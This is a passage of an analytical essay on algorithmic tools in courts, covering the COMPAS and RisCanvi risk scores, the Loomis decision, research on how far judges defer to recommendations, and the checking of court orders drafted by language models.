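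Buckland takes the promise of consistency seriously but warns that software can be consistently wrong. He imagines a tool trained on past asylum decisions that were biased against applicants from Chad. The tool would repeat the bias, and its refusals would then become training data. It would harm every Chadian applicant in the country, whereas a prejudiced judge harms only the people who come before that judge. However, a bias repeated across thousands of decisions is easier to find with statistics.

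Accuracy is harder to claim than consistency, because courts rarely learn the right answer. Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix discuss a well-known program that predicted with 79 percent accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Accuracy here means agreement with the court, so a program that scored 100 percent would reproduce all of the court's mistakes. In asylum cases, the right answer depends on what would happen to the applicant back home, and nobody finds out if the applicant stays. Claims of accuracy are much stronger for questions with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a deadline, but few people would insist that judges work those out themselves.

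How much a gain in consistency should count also depends on why one thinks the judge must decide. Someone who values being able to contest a decision only because it corrects errors should accept a machine that makes fewer of them, but someone who thinks a litigant deserves an answer from a person will not. Judicial independence is difficult to weigh against consistency because it matters most in the few cases where a government badly wants a particular result, and those cases barely affect an average.

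Software can improve consistency while leaving the decision to the judge, so courts may not need to choose between the two. Buckland mentions legal scholar Cass Sunstein's suggestion that algorithms could help judges notice their own biases. A court could show the judge with the 5 percent grant rate that a colleague in the same court has a rate of 88 percent, and ask both to explain the difference.

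## Risk scores as the hard case

A judge can compare a transcript with what a witness just said, but a risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, so the judge has nothing to compare it with. Contini and colleagues describe an "unbridgeable accountability gap" here, using COMPAS and RisCanvi as their two examples.

### From a questionnaire to a rating

COMPAS has 22 scales built on 137 variables. The data come from the defendant's criminal record, the current charges and a multiple-choice questionnaire that the defendant or a probation officer fills in. The program compares this profile with the records of people whose later behaviour is known. In Wisconsin, the judge then sees a bar chart that rates the defendant from one to ten on three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The company that sells COMPAS sets the weights. A buyer can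 have the scores adjusted to the local population, but the company usually makes the adjustments too.

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to assess inmates every six months, and the ratings influence parole decisions. Psychologists, criminologists and social workers enter what they learn from files, interviews and relatives, while the system imports criminal and prison records automatically. A short version uses 10 factors and rates the inmate as low or high risk. The full version uses 43 factors and adds a medium level. Each version rates five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaching the terms of a sentence, violent reoffending and reoffending in general.

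Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, prints the weights that the short version uses for violence in prison:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Convicted (not awaiting trial) | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

The cut-off for high risk is 5 points. A convicted inmate with a history of violence and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low. The same person awaiting trial would score 5 and reach the cut-off. A team led by the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo chose these weights in 2010 using expert knowledge. For general reoffending and breaches of sentence, RisCanvi now uses logistic regression, a statistical method that calculates the weights from past cases.

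### Who can see the weights

Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, examined RisCanvi from the outside. Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews that Eticas found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. According to Contini and colleagues, Eticas could list the tool's 43 factors but could not get their weights or easily work them out from the available data.

The table above qualifies that finding, since at least one set of weights is now in print. Dribia also had the source code and the developers' reports, so it could rebuild all ten formulas. But the software had no documentation, and any query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. For breaches of sentence, the short version's cut-off was 3.20 in the developers' report but 0.97 in the running program, so anyone who had checked a rating against the report would have used the wrong cut-off.

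Contini and colleagues, citing Eticas, write that inmates are often unaware of the assessment and do not learn their risk level. Yet over 60 percent of the factors, such as the influence of friends, can change, so an inmate who knew the rating could try to improve it.

The COMPAS developers' claim that agencies have full access to the scoring is hard to reconcile with *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided four years before they made it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin recorded that the company treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. The state's corrections department had chosen COMPAS for statewide use, but the state and the defence still disagreed about how the program used gender. The defence thought that being male raised the score, while the state said that the program only compared men with other men. If the department had full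 access, it is odd that nobody used it to settle the question.

Access may have improved since then, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, still describes the company's documentation as limited. It also reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a simple linear formula. This supports the company's statement that COMPAS does not use machine learning.

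Sources disagree on whether such a formula counts as AI. Dribia counts logistic regression as AI but not RisCanvi's older weighted sums, so by its definition two of the five ratings come from AI. Contini and colleagues call both methods classical statistics. The label may affect which laws apply.

RisCanvi may become more complex, because Dribia recommended replacing its formulas with a machine learning model. The model could identify 10 to 20 percentage points more of the people who go on to reoffend without raising more false alarms. Unlike the current tool, it would show how much each factor contributed to a particular rating. As of February 2025, the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year, according to the newspaper Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025). A better formula would not have helped with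 most of those prisoners, because staff had not assessed them or had let their assessments expire.

### A score about similar people

Even if the formula is public and every input is correct, the judge cannot tell whether the score is right about the defendant, because the score describes a group. The company's own guide to COMPAS, which the Wisconsin court quotes, says that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level".

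If 60 of every 100 people with a certain profile reoffend, the profile cannot show whether a particular defendant belongs with the 60 or the 40, since all 100 have the same profile. The judge may know something else about him, such as that he has just found a job. But without knowing how the tool weights each factor, the judge cannot tell whether employment already affects the score, and may count the job twice or not at all.

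The score can also seem to a judge to contradict the defendant's file even when it is calculated correctly. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence on record. The score indicates that people like the defendant are often violent later.

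One defendant's later conduct cannot show whether a risk score was accurate, since someone who reoffends could have had a risk of 60 percent or 20 percent. Researchers can test the scores only across many people, by checking whether about 60 in 100 of those given a risk of 60 percent reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of these tools report this test.

### Mistakes that never come to light

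In an invented example, a court acts on risk scores for 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would reoffend if released. The tool flags 60 percent of those 300 and 25 percent of the other 700.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 175 | 355 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 525 | 645 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

These numbers are realistic. Dribia applied the short version of RisCanvi to people who had left Catalan prisons in 2015, just under 30 percent of whom reoffended. The tool flagged 60 percent of those who reoffended and 31 percent of those who did not.

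If the court detains everyone the tool flags, it detains 175 people who would not have committed a new offence if released. None of them can prove this, because they are in detention. The 120 people whom the tool missed go free and commit new offences, and newspapers may report on those who are caught. The tool has made 295 mistakes, but the public can see at most 120 of them, all of which look like too much leniency.

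This affects the blame a judge can expect. A judge who releases a flagged defendant has about a 51 percent chance (180 / 355) of seeing a new offence, with a written warning already in the file. Detaining someone the tool did not flag would be a mistake 81 percent of the time (525 / 645), but nobody could show that it was one. If an unflagged defendant reoffends after release, the judge can at least say that the score was low. So although the judge is formally accountable for all 295 mistakes, a judge who only wanted to avoid criticism would detain everyone the tool flags, and perhaps some of the others too.

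The missing outcomes are also a problem for research. Detained people would not necessarily have behaved like released people with the same score, since the judge may have detained them because of something the score left out, such as a threat made in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in a study of American bail decisions, using cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. If one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another releases 80, the two groups of defendants should be similar on average, so the behaviour of the extra ten people released suggests how some of the stricter judge's detainees would have behaved. Researchers have to make assumptions about the ten whom even the lenient judge detains. At best, this method shows roughly how many people a court detained unnecessarily, but not which ones.

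The number of hidden mistakes also depends on the cut-off. Suppose raising it reduces the flagged group to 90 people who would reoffend and 50 who would not. The court then wrongly detains 125 fewer people, but 90 more of those it releases go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the choice of cut-off as a question of values, because it depends on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is. Experts made that choice for RisCanvi, and a Catalan judge who sees only the word "high" cannot tell how cautious they were.

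### Two accurate tools, two answers

Suppose a second tool produces the same table, with 180 correct flags and 175 wrong ones. It could still flag different people. If the first tool gives more weight to youth and the second to earlier convictions, they may differ on whether to flag a 22-year-old with one conviction or a 50-year-old with six.

The two tools could disagree about many defendants. If their flags were independent within each group, both would flag 108 of the 300 people who would reoffend (60 percent of 60 percent) and about 44 of the other 700, for a total of 152. Each tool would flag another 203 people alone, so the two would disagree about some 406 of the 1,000 defendants. Real tools should agree more often than this because they use much of the same information, such as criminal records.

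Many tools are about equally accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would get 50 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six American pretrial tools, including COMPAS, scored between 64 and 73 percent. For general reoffending, Dribia found 68 percent for RisCanvi's short version and 65 percent for the full one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence is too weak to show which tools are most reliable.

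When two risk tools are similarly accurate, a ministry has no strong reason to prefer either, but its choice may determine whether a particular defendant is rated high risk. If he complains that the other tool would have rated him low risk, the ministry can truthfully answer that its own tool is just as accurate. That answer justifies buying the tool, but it doesn't explain why he should be in custody rather than someone else.

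### What the Wisconsin court decided

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk measures. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

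Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that he had a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on a group, and that the program took his gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

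The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the scores, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests, and that he had seen the same report as the judge. It said a score based on group data could contribute to an individual sentence if other factors also supported the sentence. It also found that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

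The first answer confuses the inputs with the output. Loomis could have corrected the number of arrests, but he could not have argued that the formula gave them too much weight.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the determining factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In addition, every report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

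- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the program uses a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send an offender to prison but may use it to consider whether the offender would be safe in the community, and for many offenders these are nearly the same question. The court also accepted that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight", because he later said that he would have passed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but he had named the score as one of his reasons at sentencing, and people don't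 always know what influenced them. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges who consider such tools to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This would help an appeal court, although it would still be relying on the judge's own account of that reasoning.

A judge can learn from the warnings that scores can be wrong, but not which ones are. In the invented example, a judge who knew all five warnings still could not separate the 175 from the 180, and could only trust every score a little less, including the accurate ones. The warnings also contain no numbers. A judge would learn more from being told that about half of the people with a high score do not reoffend, though that too describes the group and not the individual defendant. The court admitted that it could not evaluate the research on COMPAS, so it seems unlikely that a trial judge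 could do so between hearings.

### Would a judge do better alone?

Supporters of risk scores can concede much of this and still defend the scores, partly because secrecy is avoidable. RisCanvi's published table, for example, would let an inmate's lawyer ask why being poor should add two points to a prediction of violence.

Authorities can also test a tool on the local population, then repair it or stop using it if it performs poorly. In California, a 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second study in 2010 concluded that it was reliable, except for its violence scale, which fell short of the usual standard. Dribia found that RisCanvi's accuracy in predicting violent reoffending, measured with the same random pairs, had dropped from about 80 percent in the original 2010 study to 68 percent.

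The strongest defence of risk scores is that a judge's prediction fails the same check. If a judge detains a man because he seems dangerous, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended, and how the judge weighed each factor is at least as hidden as the weights in COMPAS. Judges may also weigh factors more crudely than they believe. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

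Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. In their simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. But they built that algorithm for research, and a court cannot assume the product it buys is as good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of the PSA, a widely used American pretrial tool, in which the tool's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh and were wrong more often than the judges' decisions.

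This defence partly weakens Contini and colleagues' argument. The missing check affects any prediction of what an individual will do, whether a person or a program makes it, so it alone does not show that judges should predict without software. But judges and software still differ in other ways. A judge who thinks a man will flee because he missed three hearings has to say so, and the man can answer that he was in hospital. The same missed hearings may raise his COMPAS score without anyone asking why he missed them. How much this matters in practice depends on how much weight judges give the score, which Contini and colleagues fear they will find hard to resist.

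Courts can also reduce how often they need to predict. A bail judge usually has to consider whether the defendant will come back for trial, but a sentencing judge also has aims that don't require prediction, such as punishing the offender for what he did. The Wisconsin court called a risk tool a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. If a judge gives a burglar 14 months because the burglary deserves it, the judge doesn't have to guess what the burglar will do next, and the burglar can dispute the reasons on the facts of the case.

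## Whether judges follow the machine

Catalan prison staff change RisCanvi's rating in fewer than 5 percent of cases. They must give reasons for changing a rating but not for accepting one. Contini and colleagues read the low figure as a sign that the tool has significant influence, and they describe judges as answering for decisions in effect made by systems like RisCanvi and COMPAS. Their charge of undue influence depends on judges paying attention to the scores, because even a secret formula would not threaten the independence of judges who ignored it.

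The figure comes from the audit summarised in Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, and other sources give similar figures. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official says that the staff who validate the algorithm's ratings agree with them "in 95% of cases, if not more". *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a disagreement rate of 3.2 percent.

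These figures all describe prison staff, such as psychologists and social workers. A judge deciding on an inmate's release sees the rating only afterwards, and none of the figures shows how often judges follow it.

### What an override rate can show

Even for the staff, a low override rate does not show whether the tool has a lot of influence or hardly any. Suppose they change 4 of every 100 ratings, an override rate of 4 percent. If they would have disagreed with the tool in 5 of those 100 cases had they never seen its rating, the tool has changed one result. If they would have disagreed in 40, it has changed 36.

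A judge's decisions can match an algorithm's recommendations even if the judge has never seen them. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates refused to release the defendant without cash bail in 82.5 percent of cases, so a program that always recommended refusal would have matched 82.5 percent of the decisions even if no magistrate had seen its recommendations. The researchers also built a small decision tree for each magistrate, a short series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as age and earlier warrants. They excluded the cases that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's decisions, and the trees matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers fitted the trees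 to decisions the magistrates had already made, so the trees could not have influenced those decisions, though fitting them this way also made a match easier to get.

Staff can also influence the score. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, held discussions with six experts who worked with the Catalan justice department. The experts said they sometimes "compensate" for a higher value on one factor with a lower value on another, so that the final score matches what they think the inmate deserves. Staff who do this don't need to override the score. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but the practice would produce a very low override rate even among staff who trusted their own judgment more than the tool.

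Requiring reasons for a change may discourage people from correcting the tool's rating. A psychologist who thinks a rating is slightly too high may leave it alone because changing it means more paperwork. The tool's rating then goes into the file even though she disagrees with it.

Agudo and colleagues also consider the staff's agreement suspicious because, in a report they cite, only 18 percent of the inmates whom RisCanvi classified as high risk went on to reoffend. But if 18 percent is well above the rate for other inmates, staff can accept a rating of "high" without believing that the inmate will probably reoffend. The figure therefore does not show that staff should have overridden four out of five high ratings.

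Staff in Ontario who used a similar risk tool overrode its result in 15.4 percent of 40,539 cases, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021). That is at least three times the rate in Catalonia. Catalan staff may defer more to their tool, but the gap could also come from different rules about overrides or from Catalan staff adjusting their answers before the tool scores them.

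To measure the tool's influence, a prison would have to hide its rating from staff in randomly chosen cases and ask them for their own. If staff agreed with the tool 96 percent of the time when they saw its rating and 90 percent when they did not, seeing it would have changed about 6 results in 100. Researchers can also deliberately show people wrong advice, as Agudo and colleagues did.

### Wrong advice before and after

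Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 people for an online experiment modelled on RisCanvi. The participants, who were not chosen for legal experience, read three criminal cases with seven witness statements each and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. The researchers also presented assessments from a fictitious AI system, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

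Half of the participants saw the system's assessment first, chose whether to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgment. The others judged the case before they saw its assessment. In the third case, where the system's advice was wrong, 49 of the 74 people who judged first gave the right answer (66 percent), compared with 28 of the 76 who had already seen the advice (37 percent).

Of the 76 people who saw the machine's advice first, only 15 ended up with its answer when they had to confirm or modify it. Another 26 chose the right answer, so the remaining 35 must have chosen "medium". The advice therefore had a large effect even though 80 percent of people departed from the machine's answer. A high override rate does not prove that judges decide independently. A judge who reads "high risk" but thinks the defendant is harmless may compromise on a moderately strict bail condition,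 which overrides the tool but is still influenced by it.

Advice also helped when it was right. In the two earlier cases, 63 percent of those who saw it first got both answers right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first. So the experiment shows that people lean towards advice whether or not it is correct. The harm depends on how often the advice is wrong, which participants could not know.

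A second experiment used 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, which the researchers had designed to be obvious. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the system suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who judged before seeing the system's advice and 28 among those who had already seen it. That is a medium-sized effect by the usual standards of psychology.

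Courts could have judges write down a provisional view before they see the score, since that order worked better. But the benefit did not last in the first experiment. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 had the right answer before they saw the wrong advice and 32 had it afterward, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgment. A written first view might still be useful on appeal, because it would show whether the judge changed their view after seeing the score.

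The participants had no defendant in front of them and did not have to answer to anyone for their decisions. Agudo and colleagues defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which professionals behaved similarly, but Portela and colleagues found differences between the two groups. They asked people to predict whether released Catalan prisoners would return to prison, then showed them the prediction of an experimental version of RisCanvi and let them revise their own. Recruits from an online platform changed their prediction in 26 percent of cases, data scientists in 13 percent, and experts in criminology or prison work in 37 percent. The experts changed their predictions most often, although they said they kept their first prediction when they felt sure of it.

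The revisions generally improved accuracy. For the data scientists and experts together, the chance of ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender rose from 64 to 71 percent. These groups were small, however, and Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who co-wrote the study, had led RisCanvi's design. Expecting advice may also make people careless. In one round, participants who knew they would get help scored 58 percent on their first attempt, compared with 65 percent for those working alone. If judges react the same way, they may take less care over a provisional view written just before they open the score.

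Other experiments found weaker effects. In one by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Agudo and colleagues suggest two reasons: participants had already committed to their own predictions, and the researchers had told them that the program was right only 68 percent of the time. If the second reason is correct, courts might reduce judges' deference to a program at little cost by printing its accuracy rate.

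### Bail in Kentucky

Real judges have more at stake and far more information than people in an online experiment. The clearest evidence that an algorithm can influence their decisions comes from Kentucky, where judges deciding on bail could already see a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require money for release if the level was low or moderate. The formula behind the risk levels stayed the same.

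Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions before and after a policy introduced recommendations for defendants at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation, served as the control group. Relative to that group, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

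Some of this rise may have come from the risk levels, because the policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed an increase of 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off to the recommendation alone. As a further check, she looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without software that these people were low risk, yet decisions not to require money still rose by about 15 percentage points.

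A recommendation therefore changed what judges did without giving them any new information about the defendant. Someone had to decide that "moderate" should mean release without payment, and that choice affected thousands of people who never appeared before the person who made it. However, changing bail conditions does not always change who stays in jail, since some defendants can pay. Albright also credits Megan Stevenson, the law professor and economist who first studied the Kentucky policy, with an early account of how differently algorithms can work in practice than in theory.

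Human advice can have a similar effect. Albright cites a study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues of courts where officials had made mistakes on the worksheets used to calculate recommended sentences under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low by accident still affected the sentences judges gave.

### Sentencing in Virginia and a trial in Wisconsin

Virginia's courts introduced a risk tool in 2003 to identify offenders who could safely avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency, while black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendation implied. The tool's influence also declined over time, contrary to the worry of Contini and colleagues that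 people will slide into approving whatever an algorithm suggests.

In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, judges who always followed the tool would have imposed shorter sentences and fewer prison terms, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. This result depends on the assumption that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge in each of 1,891 cases received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the American pretrial tool. Judges who received it followed it about 70 percent of the time, but they made neither more nor fewer mistakes about reoffending than judges who decided without it. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

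The 70 percent figure has the same weakness as the RisCanvi figure, because judges may reach the recommended decision without having seen the recommendation. Randomisation solves this problem only if cases where judges saw the recommendation are compared with cases where they did not. That comparison showed no significant difference in errors, but the PSA could still have influenced decisions. If it led judges to detain 30 people they would otherwise have released, and to release 30 they would otherwise have detained, the error rates might barely change even though 60 people would have been treated differently.

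The trial could also have missed an effect on a few cases in every hundred. If the researchers split the cases evenly and about 30 percent of defendants had the outcome being measured, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 percentage points between the groups. The trial is still evidence against a large effect of the PSA on decisions.

### What the averages add up to

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from these and other studies that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on the tools. Their review focuses on American courts and a few tools, and it omits Albright's study, which found effects that seem more than modest.

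In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of imprisonment by 37%. If courts had previously locked up 50 of every 100 defendants, they would now lock up about 39. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite the study, call this reduction small, but 11 fewer people jailed per 100 is arguably not small. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that buys a risk tool often changes its bail rules at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the new rules with the effect of the tool.

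The findings conflict less given what each court gave its judges. Judges in Kentucky received an explicit recommendation in favour of leniency, under a policy that required them to consider the risk level. Such advice is easier to follow than a bar chart of risks from one to ten, which leaves the judge to decide what a seven means for bail. But judges in Virginia and Wisconsin also received recommendations, so the form of the advice cannot fully explain the differences. Local policy and the judges' own opinion of the tool probably matter too.

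Albright cites ethnographic research by Christin and by Pruss on a "decoupling" between how people expect courts to use algorithms and how courts use them. Contini and colleagues use the term in a different sense, which applies only when the machine does part of the judge's work. It therefore does not cover a judge who leaves the score unread.

A judge may also decide first and mention the score only if it supports the decision. The judgment then makes the tool look more influential than it was. The Loomis judgment did this if the trial judge was right that he would have passed the same sentence without the COMPAS score he cited. An appeal court that reads only the written reasons cannot tell whether the judge relied on the score.

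None of this research covers judges who receive advice from a language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude studies of software that drafts documents or finds case law. A risk score is a poor substitute for a language model's advice because it gives the judge only a number to reason from, while a language model can supply several pages of reasons that the judge may find convincing.

### Overrides that are no better than chance

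Judges who override a tool may be correcting its mistakes or adding their own. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations in an American city. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

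The study covered 62 judges, so the successful group had about six people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges seemed to differ from the others in being less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which turned out to be a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

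These results weaken one part of Contini and colleagues' argument and support another. Judges who often override the machine are not letting it decide. But if most of their overrides are no better than random, they have the power to correct its recommendations but lack the knowledge to tell which ones are wrong, as the argument about missing checks would predict.

The six or so better judges show that the difficulty can be overcome. They seem to have used facts in the case file that the algorithm did not have. A court could try to teach this by telling judges which facts the tool leaves out, so they know where their own reading of the file may improve the decision. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of the decisions that no simple formula could explain. Every decision in the sample involved a data error, charges from elsewhere that the dataset lacked, or details that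 the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had recorded in a form the software could use.

### Blame for departing from a score

Contini and colleagues ask what happens to a judge who distrusts a high risk score and releases a defendant who then commits a new crime. They also ask whether a judge would dare to keep someone in custody when the score is low. Because needless detentions are rarely discovered, judges who fear blame would probably follow high scores closely and feel freer to depart from low ones.

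The Ontario figures fit this pattern. When staff there changed a result, they raised the risk level 94.1 percent of the time. By that count, they lowered it in fewer than 400 of about 6,200 changes, and so in roughly 1 percent of all assessments. But these staff were not judges, and they may have raised the level because they knew about real dangers that the tool left out.

Albright sets out two theories of why a recommendation might affect judges' decisions. If it works only by improving their predictions, the Kentucky recommendations should have changed nothing, since judges could already see the risk levels. If it makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common, because a judge who releases someone on official advice can share the blame if the release turns out badly. Lenient decisions did become more common, which fits the second theory.

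The rise could have other explanations. Judges may have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted and felt obliged to respect it. Or they may have found it convenient to follow because they had only minutes for each case. Albright says only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability.

Elections provide another test, since a judge who needs votes has more to fear from bad publicity. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

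This is good evidence that judges respond to public scrutiny, but they may not be worried about the score. A judge who wants to look tough before an election would probably detain more people who seem dangerous even if the court had no algorithm. It would help to know whether the same judges became more willing to follow recommendations to release. If they did, they were probably using the tool to deflect blame, but if they became stricter with everybody, they were afraid of releasing the wrong person.

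Virginia's judges fit the theory less well, because they were often more lenient than the tool recommended. Sentencing judges may worry less about a crime that could happen years later than bail judges do about one that could happen next week, or the public may never have learned what the tool recommended.

All of this evidence concerns what officials do, so it bears on blame only indirectly. In a direct test, people would read about a judge who released a man who then committed a robbery. Some would read that the tool had advised release, others that it had advised detention, and the rest would read nothing about a tool. If readers blamed the judge most when the tool had advised detention, judges would have good reason to fear releasing someone despite a high risk score. Comparing the group told that the tool had advised release with the group told of no tool would show how far a score protects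 a judge who follows it.

### Influence on average and in a single case

Contini and colleagues' claim that the machine in effect makes the decision seems too strong for the courts that researchers have studied. Judges in Virginia and Wisconsin often departed from the recommendations, and the best-known figure for deference comes from prison staff who may have adjusted the score to suit themselves. The weaker claim that advice can change some decisions, and that wrong advice can change them for the worse, still holds.

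It also matters who is influencing judges through the tool. The largest effect on judges was in Kentucky, where public policy set out what a low or moderate risk level should mean for bail. Much of the shift there may therefore have been proper, or at least no worse than the effect of a guideline. The influence is more objectionable when a private supplier sets secret weights, but there is weaker evidence that such suppliers' scores change decisions on a large scale.

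A small average effect still leaves open who should be accountable when a score sways a judge. If a tool's advice changes 3 in every 100 decisions, a court that hears 10,000 bail cases a year will decide 300 of them differently, some in the defendant's favour and some against. A randomised trial could estimate that number but could not identify the cases. The judge may not know which they were either, and a defendant who suspects that the score changed the decision in his case can appeal only against the judge's written reasons.

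## Court orders drafted with language models

A language model may have drafted the written reasons that a defendant can challenge on appeal. Few federal judges in the survey said they drafted with AI, but their clerks may do so without telling them. A judge can check a draft more easily than a risk score, at least in part because the judge has the case file and can look up the law.

### What a judge can look up

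The judge knows enough to recognise most mistakes in a draft order and can correct them before signing. But the judge's time is limited, and some mistakes take far longer to find than others.

Names, quotations and citations are the quickest parts of a draft order to check. A clerk can compare the parties named in the draft with those in the complaint, search the statute for the quoted words, and look up each cited case in a database. These checks are necessary because language models produce text that resembles the text they learned from. Citations follow a standard format, so a model can combine two plausible names, a court and a year into a citation for a case that does not exist. Lawyers call these inventions "hallucinations".

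Checking whether a real case supports the point the draft cites it for takes longer, because somebody has to read the case.

Suppose a model saves a clerk 180 minutes by drafting an order that cites 40 cases. If looking up each case takes five minutes, checking them all would take 200 minutes, 20 more than the model saved. Checking a random half would take 100 minutes and preserve 80 minutes of the saving. But if two of the citations were false, the clerk would have about a 76 percent chance of missing at least one.

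This example slightly overstates the checking time that the software adds, since careful chambers also check drafts that people write. If a clerk who had already read the cases would spend two minutes on each citation anyway, using the model adds three minutes per citation, or 120 minutes in all, and still saves an hour. Programs can also look up citations automatically, so the time needed to confirm that a case exists should keep falling.

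Omissions in a draft order are much harder to find. If the losing side raised six arguments and the draft answers four of them, fairly and with real citations, the judge will notice only by reading the losing side's brief. Slanted summaries are also hard to catch. "The witness admitted that he was near the school" and "the witness said that he was near the school" may report the same answer, but a judge who reads only the first version will trust the witness less. A judge who reads the briefs and evidence carefully enough to catch such problems has already done most of the work of deciding the case, so the model saves little more than the typing.

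How a draft order frames a case can matter even more. In a lawsuit over a Mississippi education law, the state's lawyers argued that the law regulates what public institutions and their employees do. Rob McDuff, the lawyer for the teachers and students who sued, replied that it would also restrict what students say in class, the Star-Herald reports. American constitutional law gives a state much more control over its own teaching than over students' speech. A draft order that begins by calling the law a limit on student speech therefore already partly decides the case for the students, and a clerk who checks all 40 citations could miss this.

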